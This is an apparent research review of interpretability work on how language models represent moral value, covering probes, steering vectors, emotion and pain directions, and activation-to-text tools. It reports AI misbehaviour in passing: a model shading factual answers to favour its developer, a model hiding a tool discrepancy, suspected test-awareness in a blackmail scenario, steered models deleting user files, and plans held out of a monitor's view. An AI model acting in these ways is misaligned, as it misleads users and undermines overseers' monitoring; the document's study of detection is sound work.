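| Model | Grammar ratings and people's moral ratings | Grammar ratings and people's grammar ratings | Price ratings and the model's moral ratings | Price ratings and real prices |
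|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | .56 | .70 | .46 | .31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | .45 | .72 | .73 | .30 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | .39 | .81 | .89 | .15 |
| Gemma 3 27B | .40 | .80 | .14 | .81 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | .09 | .96 | .46 | .61 |
| GPT-5.4 | .07 | .96 | .03 | .95 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | .06 | .98 | .00 | .94 |

Several models did well on both tests, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model Kimi K2.5. Size alone doesn't explain this, because the correlation between a model's parameter count and its confusion of grammar with morality was .03. Models from the same family tended to behave alike.

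Some of the confusion may come from the wording of the question. The price prompt asked models to "rate the sentence in terms of the value of the purchasable good", which a model could easily interpret as a question about the whole scene. When Cho and colleagues defined economic value as market price, OLMo's figure fell from .89 to .01. Defining grammaticality helped less, and six of the eleven models that had confused grammar with morality still did so. Asking for step-by-step reasoning removed the effect on grammar in all eleven, so these models could separate the two when they reasoned this way.

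Strong models' values may still affect their other answers even when the models do well on grammar and price. *Value Leakage* reports that frontier models' factual answers shift with, among other things, their preferences for morally good outcomes. For instance, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would pop when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, its developer, than when the user was thinking of investing in OpenAI.

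### What happens inside the network

Cho and colleagues also built difference-of-means vectors for the three kinds of value. For morality, they used 48 sentences about heroic acts and 48 about terrible ones. The terrible acts included setting off a nuclear device in the Mariana Trench and releasing a swarm of nanobots, so the vector might have partly detected science fiction. To check, they projected 464 scenarios from earlier psychology studies onto the vector, and the scenarios' positions along it correlated with people's moral ratings. They found no significant correlation between positions along the vector and the sizes of animals, the temperatures of US states or the wetness of weather.

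They then measured where the 68 grammar sentences fell on the morality and grammar vectors. In one layer of Qwen2.5 7B, the two sets of positions correlated at .75. Positions on the grammar vector depended on both grammar and morality, while positions on the morality vector depended only on morality. This is fairly encouraging for using a morality vector to detect wrongness, since bad grammar is unlikely to make an innocent act score as wrong. Using a vector for text quality is riskier, because a low score might come from the morality of what the text describes.

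Price was less consistent. In an early layer of Qwen2.5 7B, positions on the morality and price vectors correlated at .37, but in a middle layer the correlation was −.80. Good deeds therefore tended to fall toward the expensive end of the price vector in the early layer and toward the cheap end in the middle layer. A single scale of goodness running through the network would not easily explain this reversal, and a researcher who examined only one layer could have reported a positive or a negative correlation, depending on the layer.

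The overlap already existed in base models. Cho and colleagues suggest that the word "good" contributes to it, since people use the word for deeds, sentences and objects alike. They suspect that post-training adds to it by rewarding many kinds of good answer together, but they haven't tested either explanation.

To find out whether moral information was interfering with the other ratings, they used directional ablation. With **d** as the morality vector scaled to length 1, this changes each activation vector **x** to

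$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}-\alpha(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{d})\,\mathbf{d}$$

Setting α to 1 removes the part of **x** that lies along **d**, and setting it to 2 reverses that part. If **d** is (1, 0) and a harmful act is at (−1, 2), the act moves to (0, 2) when α is 1 and to (1, 2) when α is 2. Removal didn't work reliably, so the researchers used reversal. In Qwen2.5 7B, reversal raised the correlation between the model's price ratings and real prices from .20 to .55. It also brought the model's grammar ratings closer to people's and didn't change its ratings of animal size.

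So moral information does seem to distort the other judgements. Reversing the vector worked better than removing it, which suggests that the model also stores moral information elsewhere, a possibility that Cho and colleagues raise too. Suppose a grammar rating equals *g* + 0.5*m*, where *g* is the true grammar and *m* is the morality. If the vector carries all of *m*, removing it leaves *g*, while reversing it gives *g* − 0.5*m*, which is as distorted as the original rating. If the vector carries only half of *m*, removing it leaves *g* + 0.25*m*, while reversing it also cancels the other half and leaves *g*. Reading only this direction may therefore miss much of what the network represents about wrongness.

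### Wrong or merely unpleasant

Perhaps Qwen marked down the sentence about the abandoned children because it is sad. The usual way to test for this is a partial correlation, which estimates how far two things would still go together if a third stayed fixed:

$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Suppose morality and the price ratings correlate at .5, and pleasantness correlates at .7 with each of them. The partial correlation between morality and price, controlling for pleasantness, is (.5 − .49)/.51, or about .02, so pleasantness would account for nearly all of the original correlation. But when Claude Opus 4.8 rated the original sentences, morality and pleasantness correlated at 1.00. The denominator is then zero and no statistical adjustment can separate the two, so Cho and colleagues had to write new sentences.

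The first test used 17 scenes with no moral content, ranging from a hot bath on a cold day to the dead rat, with the same kinds of mistakes and objects added as before. If models had been responding to unpleasantness, they should have rated the unpleasant scenes as less grammatical, but on the whole they didn't. Among the eleven models that had confused grammar with morality, grammar ratings had an average correlation of .18 with pleasantness, compared with .37 with morality, and the correlation with pleasantness was statistically significant in only one model.

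By contrast, eight of nineteen models gave objects a higher price in pleasant scenes. In Qwen2.5 7B, price correlated more strongly with a scene's pleasantness (.85) than with its morality (.73), so unpleasantness alone could explain why the model priced a wall clock lower beside a stall selling fake cancer medicine.

In a second set of scenes, wrongdoers had good luck and honest people had bad luck. For example, one market trader sells almost nothing all morning but still runs after an old man to return an overpayment, while another sells out by noon and keeps the overpayment. The correlation between pleasantness and morality fell to .57 in the grammar set and .67 in the price set. In Qwen2.5 7B, morality still correlated with the grammar ratings at .30 and with the price ratings at .46 after adjusting for pleasantness.

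Cho and colleagues conclude that the confusion comes from moral value rather than general pleasantness. The evidence supports this fairly well for grammar, but for price, both moral value and pleasantness seem to matter in some models. The last test also relied on Claude's ratings of the new scenes rather than human ratings.

These tests all measured ratings of grammar and price, so they don't show whether the morality vector itself responds to unpleasantness. A direct test would project the rat sentence onto the vector and check whether its projection falls among those of the crimes. That test matters more for interpreting the position of "kill all humans".

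Cho and colleagues found that morality and grammar ratings in Qwen2.5 7B still correlated at .49 after adjusting for the probability the model assigned to each sentence, so the correlation isn't explained by immoral and ungrammatical sentences both being rare. Famous brands don't explain the overlap between price and morality either, because a price vector built without brand names overlapped with morality even more.

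### Six kinds of moral concern

According to Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham helped develop, people's moral judgements draw on several distinct concerns. One version lists care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. If a network had a single detector for moral matters, it would represent all six along one direction.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a separate probe for each concern on OLMo-2 1B, a small base model, and compared the six directions. The study distinguishes three possible results:

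- Collapse: the cosines between the directions are close to 1, so the probes have all found the same thing.
- Isolation: the cosines are close to 0, so the directions have nothing in common.
- Integration: the cosines lie in between and vary in a way that reflects how the concerns are related.

The moral directions had an average pairwise cosine of 0.26, and the cosine was positive for every pair. The same procedure gave an average of 0.013 for six non-moral concepts, including tense, grammaticality and sentiment. Reblitz-Richardson therefore describes the moral directions as integrated.

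The procedure matters a great deal here. Each moral sentence had its own neutral partner, matched for length, structure and topic. When Reblitz-Richardson instead contrasted six non-moral concepts with one shared pool of neutral sentences, the average cosine rose to 0.53. Difference vectors make it easy to see why. Take two unrelated concepts **a** and **b** and a neutral average **n**, all perpendicular and of length 1. Then

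$$\cos(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{n},\,\mathbf{b}-\mathbf{n})=\frac{\mathbf{n}\cdot\mathbf{n}}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2}}=0.5$$

The concepts have nothing in common, and the whole similarity comes from subtracting the same **n** twice.

The comparison with 0.013 shows that the six moral directions have something in common, but it is less clear that what they share is morality. The six moral concerns are related to one another, whereas tense and sentiment are not. Six sports or six diseases might share a direction too, so a set of related concepts like these would have been a more demanding control.

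Reblitz-Richardson also suggests that the shared part may be emotional salience, because moral sentences tend to be emotionally charged. The study proposes testing this by building probes for positive and negative feelings with matched neutral partners, but doesn't run the experiment. Emotion is a serious rival explanation. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering along emotion directions changed the tone of a model's text so much that three raters agreed on which side of neutral every item fell. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) builds such a direction from short first-person passages about feelings and removes the main variation found in neutral text, much as Sofroniew and colleagues did.

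The study's more basic limitation, as evidence about a good–bad axis, is that its probes were trained to separate moral sentences from neutral ones rather than right from wrong. Sentences about rescuing a child and hurting one both concern care, so both could score highly.

Reblitz-Richardson also tested whether the concerns fall into the two groups that the theory predicts, with care, fairness and liberty in one and loyalty, authority and sanctity in the other. There are ten ways to split six concerns into two groups of three, and the predicted split never ranked above fourth. The most common pairing was care with sanctity, which crosses the two groups. Even if the predicted split had ranked first, the *p*-value would have been 1/10, above the usual threshold of .05.

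The last experiment used dilemmas between two concerns. In one, which sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for each of the fifteen pairs of concerns and measured how much of the probe's direction lay in the plane spanned by the two concerns' directions. The share was about 12%, compared with 4% for planes of unrelated concerns and 0.1% for a random direction. The two concerns contributed about equally.

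Reblitz-Richardson takes this as evidence that the model represents the moral tension itself rather than a judgement it has already reached. But the probes were trained to tell dilemmas from neutral text, using labels that didn't indicate who was right, so training didn't push them to detect a verdict even if the model had reached one. Much of the remaining 88% may come from writing style, because the dilemmas were short narratives and the original moral sentences were plain statements.

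Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, had studied five of these concerns some months earlier in two post-trained chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For a stricter contrast than neutral text, they used breaches of social convention, such as wearing a dressing gown to the office, which is odd but wrongs nobody. Subtracting such cases should remove whatever the vector would otherwise pick up about strange or rule-breaking behaviour.

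The vectors were tested on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. In Qwen, every vector separated posts about its own concern from non-moral posts. In Llama, the care vector did this well, but the fairness vector did it weakly and in some layers scored fairness posts lower than non-moral ones.

When Yu and colleagues contrasted the concerns directly with one another, Llama hardly separated fairness, loyalty and authority. The distances between these three were 0.1 or less, while care and loyalty were 1.7 apart. Qwen separated the three more clearly. Yu and colleagues think post-training may have merged them in Llama by rewarding obedience, helpfulness and avoidance of bias together, but this is a guess because they didn't test base models.

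Llama's near-collapse doesn't contradict the integration in OLMo, because the two studies used different models, contrasts and measures. Yu and colleagues also tested more thoroughly whether the directions affect the model's behavior. Adding the care vector to Llama's activations raised its care score on a moral questionnaire about six times as much as adding the authority vector raised its authority score. Reblitz-Richardson included no random direction for comparison in the steering tests and treats them as preliminary.

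### Whether people mix these things up too

People's judgements also influence one another, so the overlap described so far may not be a fault. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike found that army officers who rated a soldier highly for physique also tended to rate him highly for intelligence and character, which he called the halo effect. Yu and colleagues cite studies in which people's moral concerns, such as care and fairness, correlate with one another, and brain scans in which the activity for these concerns overlaps but remains distinguishable. A network that learned its concepts from human writing should perhaps have some overlap too, and an average cosine of 0.26 between moral concerns could accurately reflect the human concepts.

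The overlap in models should therefore be judged against the overlap people show on the same task. Cho and colleagues measured human overlap for grammar, and the models' correlation of .46 is far above the human correlation of .05. For price, they used retail prices and didn't ask anyone to value the objects. People might also undervalue a clock beside a stall of fake medicine, so the price results show that models misjudge prices, but not that people would avoid the same mistakes. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) compares models with people on the effect of feelings. Adding positive or negative emotion to a situation shifted most models' moral ratings in the matching direction, but only one of the human annotators showed the full pattern.

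The objection is strongest when the question is whether a model's concepts resemble ours, but it doesn't help much with interpreting a score on an axis. If a vector responds to both wrongness and unpleasantness, a low score could come from either, even if people's brains work the same way.

### Choosing control sets

The table below lists controls for testing the claim that an axis tracks wrongness. Most come from these studies. The third and last rows are additions that the findings give reason to include.

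| Texts to test | What they help rule out | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant events that are nobody's fault, such as the dead rat | The axis tracks unpleasantness | The rat lands among the crimes |
| Honest people with bad luck and wrongdoers with good luck | Wrongness adds nothing to unpleasantness | The lucky cheat scores above the unlucky honest trader |
| Surgery and boxing, alongside fraud and broken promises | The axis tracks violence as a topic | Surgery scores below fraud |
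| One deed with different grammar or background objects | The axis tracks quality or price | The deed's score changes with the spelling or the watch |
| Harmless breaches of convention | The axis tracks oddness or rule-breaking | The dressing gown scores like a theft |
| Another family of related concepts, with vectors built in the same way | The method creates the similarity | Six diseases are as similar as six moral concerns |

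These controls have to cover the layer where the researcher will measure the thought, since the link between morality and price changed sign between layers of a single network. They also need enough examples to detect a problem at the usual significance threshold. A test whose lowest possible *p*-value is .10 can't do that, so passing it means little.

If a control fails, the researcher can add those texts to the training examples with the correct labels and refit the probe. The new probe needs new tests, because it may have learned only that texts about rats don't describe wrongs. The Deep Value Benchmark (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) deliberately confounds a deep value, such as a moral principle, with a superficial feature in examples of human preferences, to find out which one a model learns. A researcher could do the same with a probe by training it only on wrongs that are violent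 and then testing it on fraud.

For the thought of killing everyone, the most useful control is probably a pair of sentences such as "A man kills all humans" and "An asteroid kills all humans". The deaths, the topic and most of the words are the same, but only the first has a wrongdoer. If both sentences get similar scores, the axis may be measuring how terrible the outcome is, or only how often people write about death in a grim tone. The axis has picked up something much closer to wrongness if the sentence about the man scores clearly lower, the gap persists across many such pairs, and the gap disappears when the man and the asteroid each harmlessly set off an alarm instead.

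## Reading a thought about a harmful action in context

In the sentences about the man and the asteroid, someone or something plainly kills everyone. Most text is less direct. A user may write that "kill all humans" is three words long, or that a robot has no plan to kill all humans. A novelist may give the plan to a villain, and a philosophy student may ask whether carrying it out would be wrong. A model working as an agent might even write it as its own next step. Anyone placing the thought on a good–bad axis has to decide which of these cases matters, and then which activation vector to read. A model with 60 layers produces 600 vectors for a ten-token sentence, one for each token at each layer.

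The choice of token can determine a probe's result in advance. A language model processes text from left to right, so the vector at one token can't depend on the words after it. For example, "Killing all humans would be monstrous" and "Killing all humans would be wonderful" have identical vectors at "humans" in every layer, so any probe applied there must give both sentences the same score. The difference between condemnation and praise can only appear at the last word or later.

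### What the later layers add

Sofroniew and colleagues tested how context changes the readings from their emotion vectors. In one prompt, a cheerful user who has just taken Tylenol (a brand of paracetamol) says the pain is gone and asks for help getting more. The dose is either 1,000 mg, which is safe, or 8,000 mg, which is life-threatening. The early layers showed no clear difference at the one digit that differs between the two versions. In later layers, the vector for "terrified" was more active for the larger dose, and the gap was widest at the last token before the model's reply.

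The user is in a good mood, so the vector doesn't just reflect the user's feelings. Sofroniew and colleagues think it reflects the model's assessment of the situation. This example is better evidence that the model represents danger than a grim news story would be, because its wording isn't grim. A plan to kill everyone written like a logistics report would be a harder version of the same test. But an accidental overdose is dangerous without being morally wrong, so the result concerns how bad an outcome is, and a vector for wrongness might behave differently.

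Negation also takes several layers to resolve. The researchers compared messages in which users said they felt an emotion with messages in which they said they didn't. At the emotion word, that emotion's vector was about equally active in the early layers of both. By the late layers, it stayed high in the first case but dropped to nearly zero in the negated one. If harm works the same way, an early-layer probe would give "I would never poison anyone" much the same score as a confession. Even in the late layers, the denied emotion faded but didn't turn into its opposite, so a promise not to poison anyone might be represented as neutral rather than good.

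In another sixteen scenarios, two people had different emotions. When a later word such as "her" referred back to a calm friend, activation along the "calm" vector was low in the early layers and rose in the later ones, which had retrieved the emotion of the person the word referred to. In a story about a gleeful man murdering a terrified woman, a researcher could therefore get a pleasant reading at "he" and an unpleasant one at "she", although both words come from an account of the same crime.

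Context can also affect the reading of words that have no emotional content of their own. In one pair of prompts, a user's ten-year marriage has been going either well or badly, and the user then describes an anniversary party with live music in identical words. During the description of the party, the early-layer readings hardly differed between the two prompts, but the late-layer readings still differed substantially.

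### The user's words and the coming reply

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which the user's mood differs from the tone of a sensible reply, such as one from a user who has put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency. A chat model's input ends with a marker for the start of the assistant's turn, and in this study the marker's last token was a colon. The emotion readings at the end of the user's message and at the colon had a correlation of only 0.11.

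They then had the model write the first 20 tokens of each reply. Readings at the colon predicted the emotion in the reply much better (*r* = 0.87) than readings at the user's last token did (*r* = 0.59). Eight prompts are too few to make the exact figures reliable, but the gap is large. By the colon, the vectors seem to reflect what the model is about to write. If a user threatens to kill someone and "calm" is high at the colon, the model may be about to answer calmly. That reading wouldn't show that the model represents the threat as harmless.

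The study also found separate representations for the current speaker's feelings and the other party's. The two sets of directions were nearly perpendicular, so a vector for the current speaker's fear would barely register the other party's. Neither set was specific to the human or the assistant, and renaming the two parties "Person 1" and "Person 2" produced very similar vectors. Because the model uses the same "afraid" direction for any character who is speaking, finding it active during the assistant's turn is weak evidence of anything peculiar to the assistant.

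A frightened person usually stays frightened while talking about something else. To look for a similar lasting state in the model, Sofroniew and colleagues trained a classifier on dialogues in which a character had a stated emotion but might be hiding it or talking about a neutral topic. The classifier picked the right emotion out of fifteen in 39% to 83% of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 6.7% for guessing. But it barely activated on ordinary documents, and the passages with the highest scores had little to do with emotion. The researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

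If the model does track a lasting emotion, they think it either stores the emotion in a form that a linear probe can't read or looks it up from earlier tokens when it becomes relevant. The second possibility matters when monitoring a model for harmful plans. A model could form a plan early in a long task, spend thousands of tokens on routine work, and then retrieve the plan through its attention heads. A researcher who checked only the routine work would find nothing wrong. So a thought need not correspond to any single vector, and finding nothing harmful in some tokens and layers doesn't rule it out in others.

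### Harmful requests and refusals

When a user asks for help with something harmful, a model may represent both that the request is harmful and that it is going to refuse. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that language models encode the two separately. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness encoded mainly at the last token of the user's instruction. This fits the emotion results, in which readings at the end of the user's message were quite different from those at the start of the reply.

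The harmfulness direction measures something about the content of a request such as "kill all humans", so it is closer to association or judgement, while the refusal direction concerns what the model will do next, which is conduct. A model that refuses to help a programmer kill a frozen process might have a high refusal score and a low harmfulness score. A researcher who had only the refusal score could wrongly conclude that the model represents killing the process as harmful.

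The difference-of-means method makes it easy to build a harmfulness direction, but the result can easily track something other than harm. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* examines one set of instructions in which 84% of the harmful ones ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. Most of the rest presumably ended in punctuation. Because the method uses the vector at the last token, it can pick up this difference in endings. In 71 of 75 training runs, the final token explained where instructions fell along the supposed harm direction. Giving every instruction the same ending would be a simple precaution.

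### Bad for whom?

A migraine is bad for the person who has it, an insult is bad for its target, and the death of all humans would be bad for humans. A network might represent each of these as bad in general, or might represent harm differently depending on who suffers it. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a direction for pain in 25 open-weight models and tested whose pain it responds to.

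They used "pain" broadly, to include physical pain, grief, humiliation, repeated failure and being forced to act against one's values. For controls, they wrote sentences about fear, about anger and disgust, about things going badly in the world, about painless sensations such as the weight of a blanket, and about nothing emotional. They subtracted the controls' average from the pain sentences' average, then removed the main directions of variation among the controls. On sentences not used in this procedure, a random pain sentence scored higher than a random control at least 91% of the time in every model.

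The direction might still have represented injury rather than pain. To check, the researchers wrote sentences about injured people who feel nothing. These scored between about −0.4 and +0.3 standard deviations, while the pain sentences averaged between +0.7 and +0.9. The sentences about painless injuries still scored above the other controls, so the direction seems to pick up injury slightly.

The pain direction is best understood as what remains of pain after removing much of what it shares with other bad things. The researchers first computed it by subtracting controls that included sentences about fear and negative emotion. This lowered its average cosines with fear and negative emotion to 0.12 and 0.21, so it looked almost unrelated to general unpleasantness. When they built every direction by subtracting neutral text instead, the cosines rose to 0.58 and 0.77.

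Tagliabue and colleagues then ran the models on 420 short conversations. In some, the user insulted the model, rejected its work or threatened to shut it down. In others, the user was grieving, in physical pain or otherwise distressed, and the rest were neutral. For comparison, they added 60 messages in which the user was kind to the model. The table gives the average score just before the model's reply, in standard deviations.

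| Conversation | Pain | Fear | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm aimed at the model | +0.43 | +0.16 | +0.23 |
| A suffering user | −0.60 | +0.38 | +0.29 |
| Neutral | −0.35 | −0.74 | −0.79 |
| Kindness to the model | −0.03 | −0.65 | −0.58 |

The pain direction responded to hostility towards the model but not to the user's suffering. Conversations in which the user had a migraine, a broken arm or a kidney stone had the lowest pain score of all 21 types, −1.43, well below casual chat. Scores on the fear and negative emotion directions were both higher for a suffering user than for a mistreated model. A researcher who relied on the pain direction alone might therefore wrongly conclude that these models don't represent a user's agony as bad. A low pain score for "kill all humans" would be just as uninformative about how the model represents harm to people.

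Wording could explain some of this, since the hostile messages say "you" and the suffering users say "I". But the kind messages also say "you" and scored well below the hostile ones, so the word alone isn't enough to explain the difference. In a second check, the researchers rewrote messages such as "You're an idiot" so that users aimed the same insults at themselves. The insults then scored only about half as far above neutral conversations. Part of the response therefore depends on whom the insult targets, although users who insult themselves are also suffering, which lowers the score anyway.

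Further tests make it doubtful that the direction represents harm to the model itself. The researchers swapped the roles, giving the assistant the hostile lines and taking the reading where the user was about to answer. The scores hardly changed (+0.46 for harm and −0.52 for the other speaker's suffering). Telling the model that it was Marie Curie or a talking teapot also made little difference. But in the typical model, the gap between harm and suffering shrank to about a fifth of its original size when the lines became dialogue between two characters in a book.

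These results are consistent with a direction that tracks harm to whoever speaks next, much as the emotion vectors followed the current speaker, human or assistant. Tagliabue and colleagues don't consider the question settled, because they couldn't tell whether the models fully took on the identities they were given, and because the network, the Assistant persona and the next speaker all coincide in an ordinary chat.

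If the direction represented something the model itself disfavours, we might expect a model steered along it to try to stop the steering. Tagliabue and colleagues gave a fine-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 32B a choice between a button that "relieves your pain" and one that did nothing. The model chose relief 86% of the time without steering, 81% with random vectors added, and only 56% with the pain vector. The pain vector also made it choose to delete the user's poems and family photos rather than their spam folder in 94% of trials, which it never did without steering. But when the researchers asked which of two buttons was better to press and which was worse, the steered model often gave the harmful one as the answer to both. The vector seems to disrupt the model's choices rather than make it prefer harm, and the researchers don't interpret the choices as a preference.

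### Translating activations into words

Researchers using a probe learn only about the property they chose to look for, so they might miss that a model represents a harmful request as a joke or a test. Several newer tools turn activations into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which estimates how small changes at one layer affect later ones and uses this to read out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. In their preliminary tests, it recovered the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions. Because the lens is a linear map, it has little capacity to add content that isn't in the activations, but its output is separate words, which don't show whether the model is planning, quoting or objecting.

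Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, generate full descriptions. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector and writes a few short passages about it. A second, truncated copy, the reconstructor, receives only those passages and tries to recover the vector. Training rewards the pair for accurate recovery, which the researchers measure as the fraction of variance explained:

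$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

Here *h* is the original vector, *ĥ* is the reconstruction and the bar again means an average. A score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and always guessing the average vector scores 0. The trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions can distinguish cases that look the same on a good–bad axis. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model learns that the engineer about to replace it is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Claude Opus 4.6 chose not to, and its written reasoning didn't mention a test. But a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If that is accurate, the model's restraint is weaker evidence about how it regards blackmail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't check the model's real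 beliefs, so they made the prompts of eleven evaluations more realistic. Signs of suspicion in the descriptions fell or stayed the same in every evaluation.

The timing of a thought can help distinguish a plan from an assessment. In another case, a rigged tool gave Opus 4.6 the answer 492 to a sum that comes to 491. The model reported 491 and never mentioned the discrepancy. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think the model noticed the mismatch as it wrote and hadn't planned to deceive.

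Many of the descriptions' specific claims are false. According to *how robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), 64% of the Opus 4.6 tool's claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28% of its claims about particular entities and 24% of its claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims recurring at several nearby tokens are more likely to be true, and they advise reading the descriptions for themes. These findings all concern claims about the input text, which anyone can check against the text. Nobody has an equivalent record of what the model was thinking, so the accuracy of a claim such as "the model considers this plan monstrous" is unknown.

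Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee true descriptions either. Before the main training, both copies learn from Claude's guesses about what a model would be attending to at some point in a text. In *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, Claude supplied false guesses on purpose. On Qwen2.5 7B, the resulting pair explained 68% of the variance, almost as much as the 70% for a pair that started from honest guesses, but fewer than 1% of its claims were true. For the pair that started from honest guesses, 7.6% of claims were true, down from 21% before the main training. These were small models trained on little data, and the Opus 4.6 tool does far better.

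Evaluative claims raise a further difficulty because the verbalizer is a language model. Given a vector that encodes only the topic of mass killing, it could add that the idea is horrifying because people usually write about mass killing that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could infer things that the activation doesn't contain, which a linear probe is much less able to do. The descriptions also don't show geometry, such as how close two concepts are. It is sensible to use the descriptions to form a hypothesis and then test it with a probe and suitable control sentences.

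Asking a direct question makes the problem worse. Activation oracles are models trained to answer questions about an activation vector, so a researcher could ask one whether the model represents an action as wrong. But the question itself suggests an answer. In tests of oracles trained by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, simple rewordings of a question shifted the oracles' scores by up to ten percentage points. One oracle explained a model's answer about electronic locks with an invented story about memorable brand names.

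Demand for such tools is growing anyway, because models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it more urgent to monitor activations directly. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey adds that investigations of unwanted behaviour, such as attacks by AI systems on real computer systems, often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

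## Testing whether the model acts on the evaluation

An accountant can correctly classify a payment as a bribe without minding bribery. To find out whether she minds, we would look at which payments she makes when she has a choice. Similarly, a language model's activations may represent a plan as monstrous in the same way they represent its length or subject, without making the model less likely to choose that plan.

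Gilg and colleagues set three conditions for calling a direction evaluative. It must predict what the model chooses, its reading for a given task must change when the model's preferences change, and altering it must change the model's choice.

### Predicting what a model chooses

They tested two chat models, Google's Gemma 3 27B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 122B, on 6,000 tasks. These included ordinary user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests, such as how to bribe employees into leaking secrets. The model received two tasks at a time, chose one and completed it. From many such choices, the researchers fitted a number μ, called a utility, to each task. An earlier report on the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, gives the formula:

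$$P(\text{A over B})=\Phi(\mu_A-\mu_B)$$

Here Φ turns a difference in utility into a probability. Two tasks with equal utilities each have a 50% chance of winning, and a task whose utility is higher by 1 wins 84% of the time.

These utilities have no natural zero, because adding 5 to all of them doesn't change any prediction. A low utility for a task therefore shows that the model prefers other tasks, but not that it would rather do nothing. *AI Wellbeing* studies models that behave as though some experiences are good for them and others bad. It does, however, report a zero point between the good and bad experiences, and it found that models try to end the bad ones when they can.

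Next, Gilg and colleagues gave the model each task on its own and recorded the residual stream at the token that ends the user's message. They trained a linear probe on 4,000 tasks to predict the fitted utilities, used 1,000 more to set the penalty on large weights, and kept the last 1,000 for testing. On the test tasks, the predictions correlated with the utilities at about 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. When they tested the probe on a topic left out of training, the correlations were 0.83 in Gemma and 0.87 in Qwen. They call the probe's weights the preference vector.

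Good predictions alone don't show that the vector is evaluative. Gemma tends to choose mathematics and fiction and avoid harmful requests, so a probe could do well just by detecting the topic. For comparison, the researchers trained a second probe on a text encoder, a network that summarises a text's content as a vector and doesn't choose between tasks. This probe predicted the utilities less well in both cases, and the gap was larger on topics left out of training.

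### The same task under a different character

Gilg and colleagues added instructions such as "you adore cheese" to change the models' preferences. On tasks about the subject of the instruction, changes in the probe's score correlated with changes in the model's choices at about 0.95. A subtler test varied only one sentence of a ten-sentence biography. For example, the character was fascinated by TED talks on AI in one version and found them painfully dull in another. When the researchers compared such versions in Gemma, the probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 cases.

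The test with harmful tasks matters most here. The researchers took 500 harmful requests and paired each with a harmless one on the same topic. They wrote replies that carried out every request, inserted them as the model's own turn, and read the probe at the end. They did this once without a character prompt and once with a prompt that cast the model as Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty for its own sake and finds helpful work disgusting. The table shows Gemma's average probe score for the harmful replies minus its average for the harmless ones.

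| | Default assistant | Damien Kross |
|---|---|---|
| Preference vector | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text-encoder probe | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The encoder processed the same conversations, including the description of Kross, and still scored the harmful replies lower. Its scores can reverse, as they did when a prompt ordered the model to lie, so it is a reasonable comparison. Adding a character also wasn't enough by itself to reverse the gap on the preference vector, which only shrank under a prompt for "Aura", an AI that believes it has experiences.

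The reversal appeared only in Gemma, and only at the end of the model's own turn. At the end of the user's message in Gemma, and at both positions in Qwen, the gap narrowed under Kross but didn't change sign. Across all kinds of task, the probe's predictions had a correlation of only 0.24 with Kross's utilities. This is better than the −0.15 obtained by assuming that Kross shares the assistant's tastes, but it explains only about 6% of the variation. The earlier report found a correlation of −0.16 for the same character, using activations from a different token.

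Even one clear case shows that the same direction can mark harm as bad when the model plays one character and good when it plays another. If the thought of killing everyone scores low on this vector, we learn that the character now speaking disfavours it, but not what the same network would favour as Kross. Kross chooses cruel acts because they are cruel, so under the Kross prompt a harmful act's preference score should rise while its score on a vector for wrongness stays the same. Reading both vectors under that prompt would be a direct way to separate judgement from preference.

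A probe trained on the assistant may not track the preferences of a character created by fine-tuning. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist, and the assistant's probe then had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's utilities. A probe trained on the sadist reached 0.71, so the model still encoded the information in some other form. In a much smaller Llama model, the assistant's probe did carry over to eleven fine-tuned characters, including one that hides malice in apparently helpful advice. Anyone using such a probe to monitor a model would therefore need to check it again after further training.

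### Changing the choice

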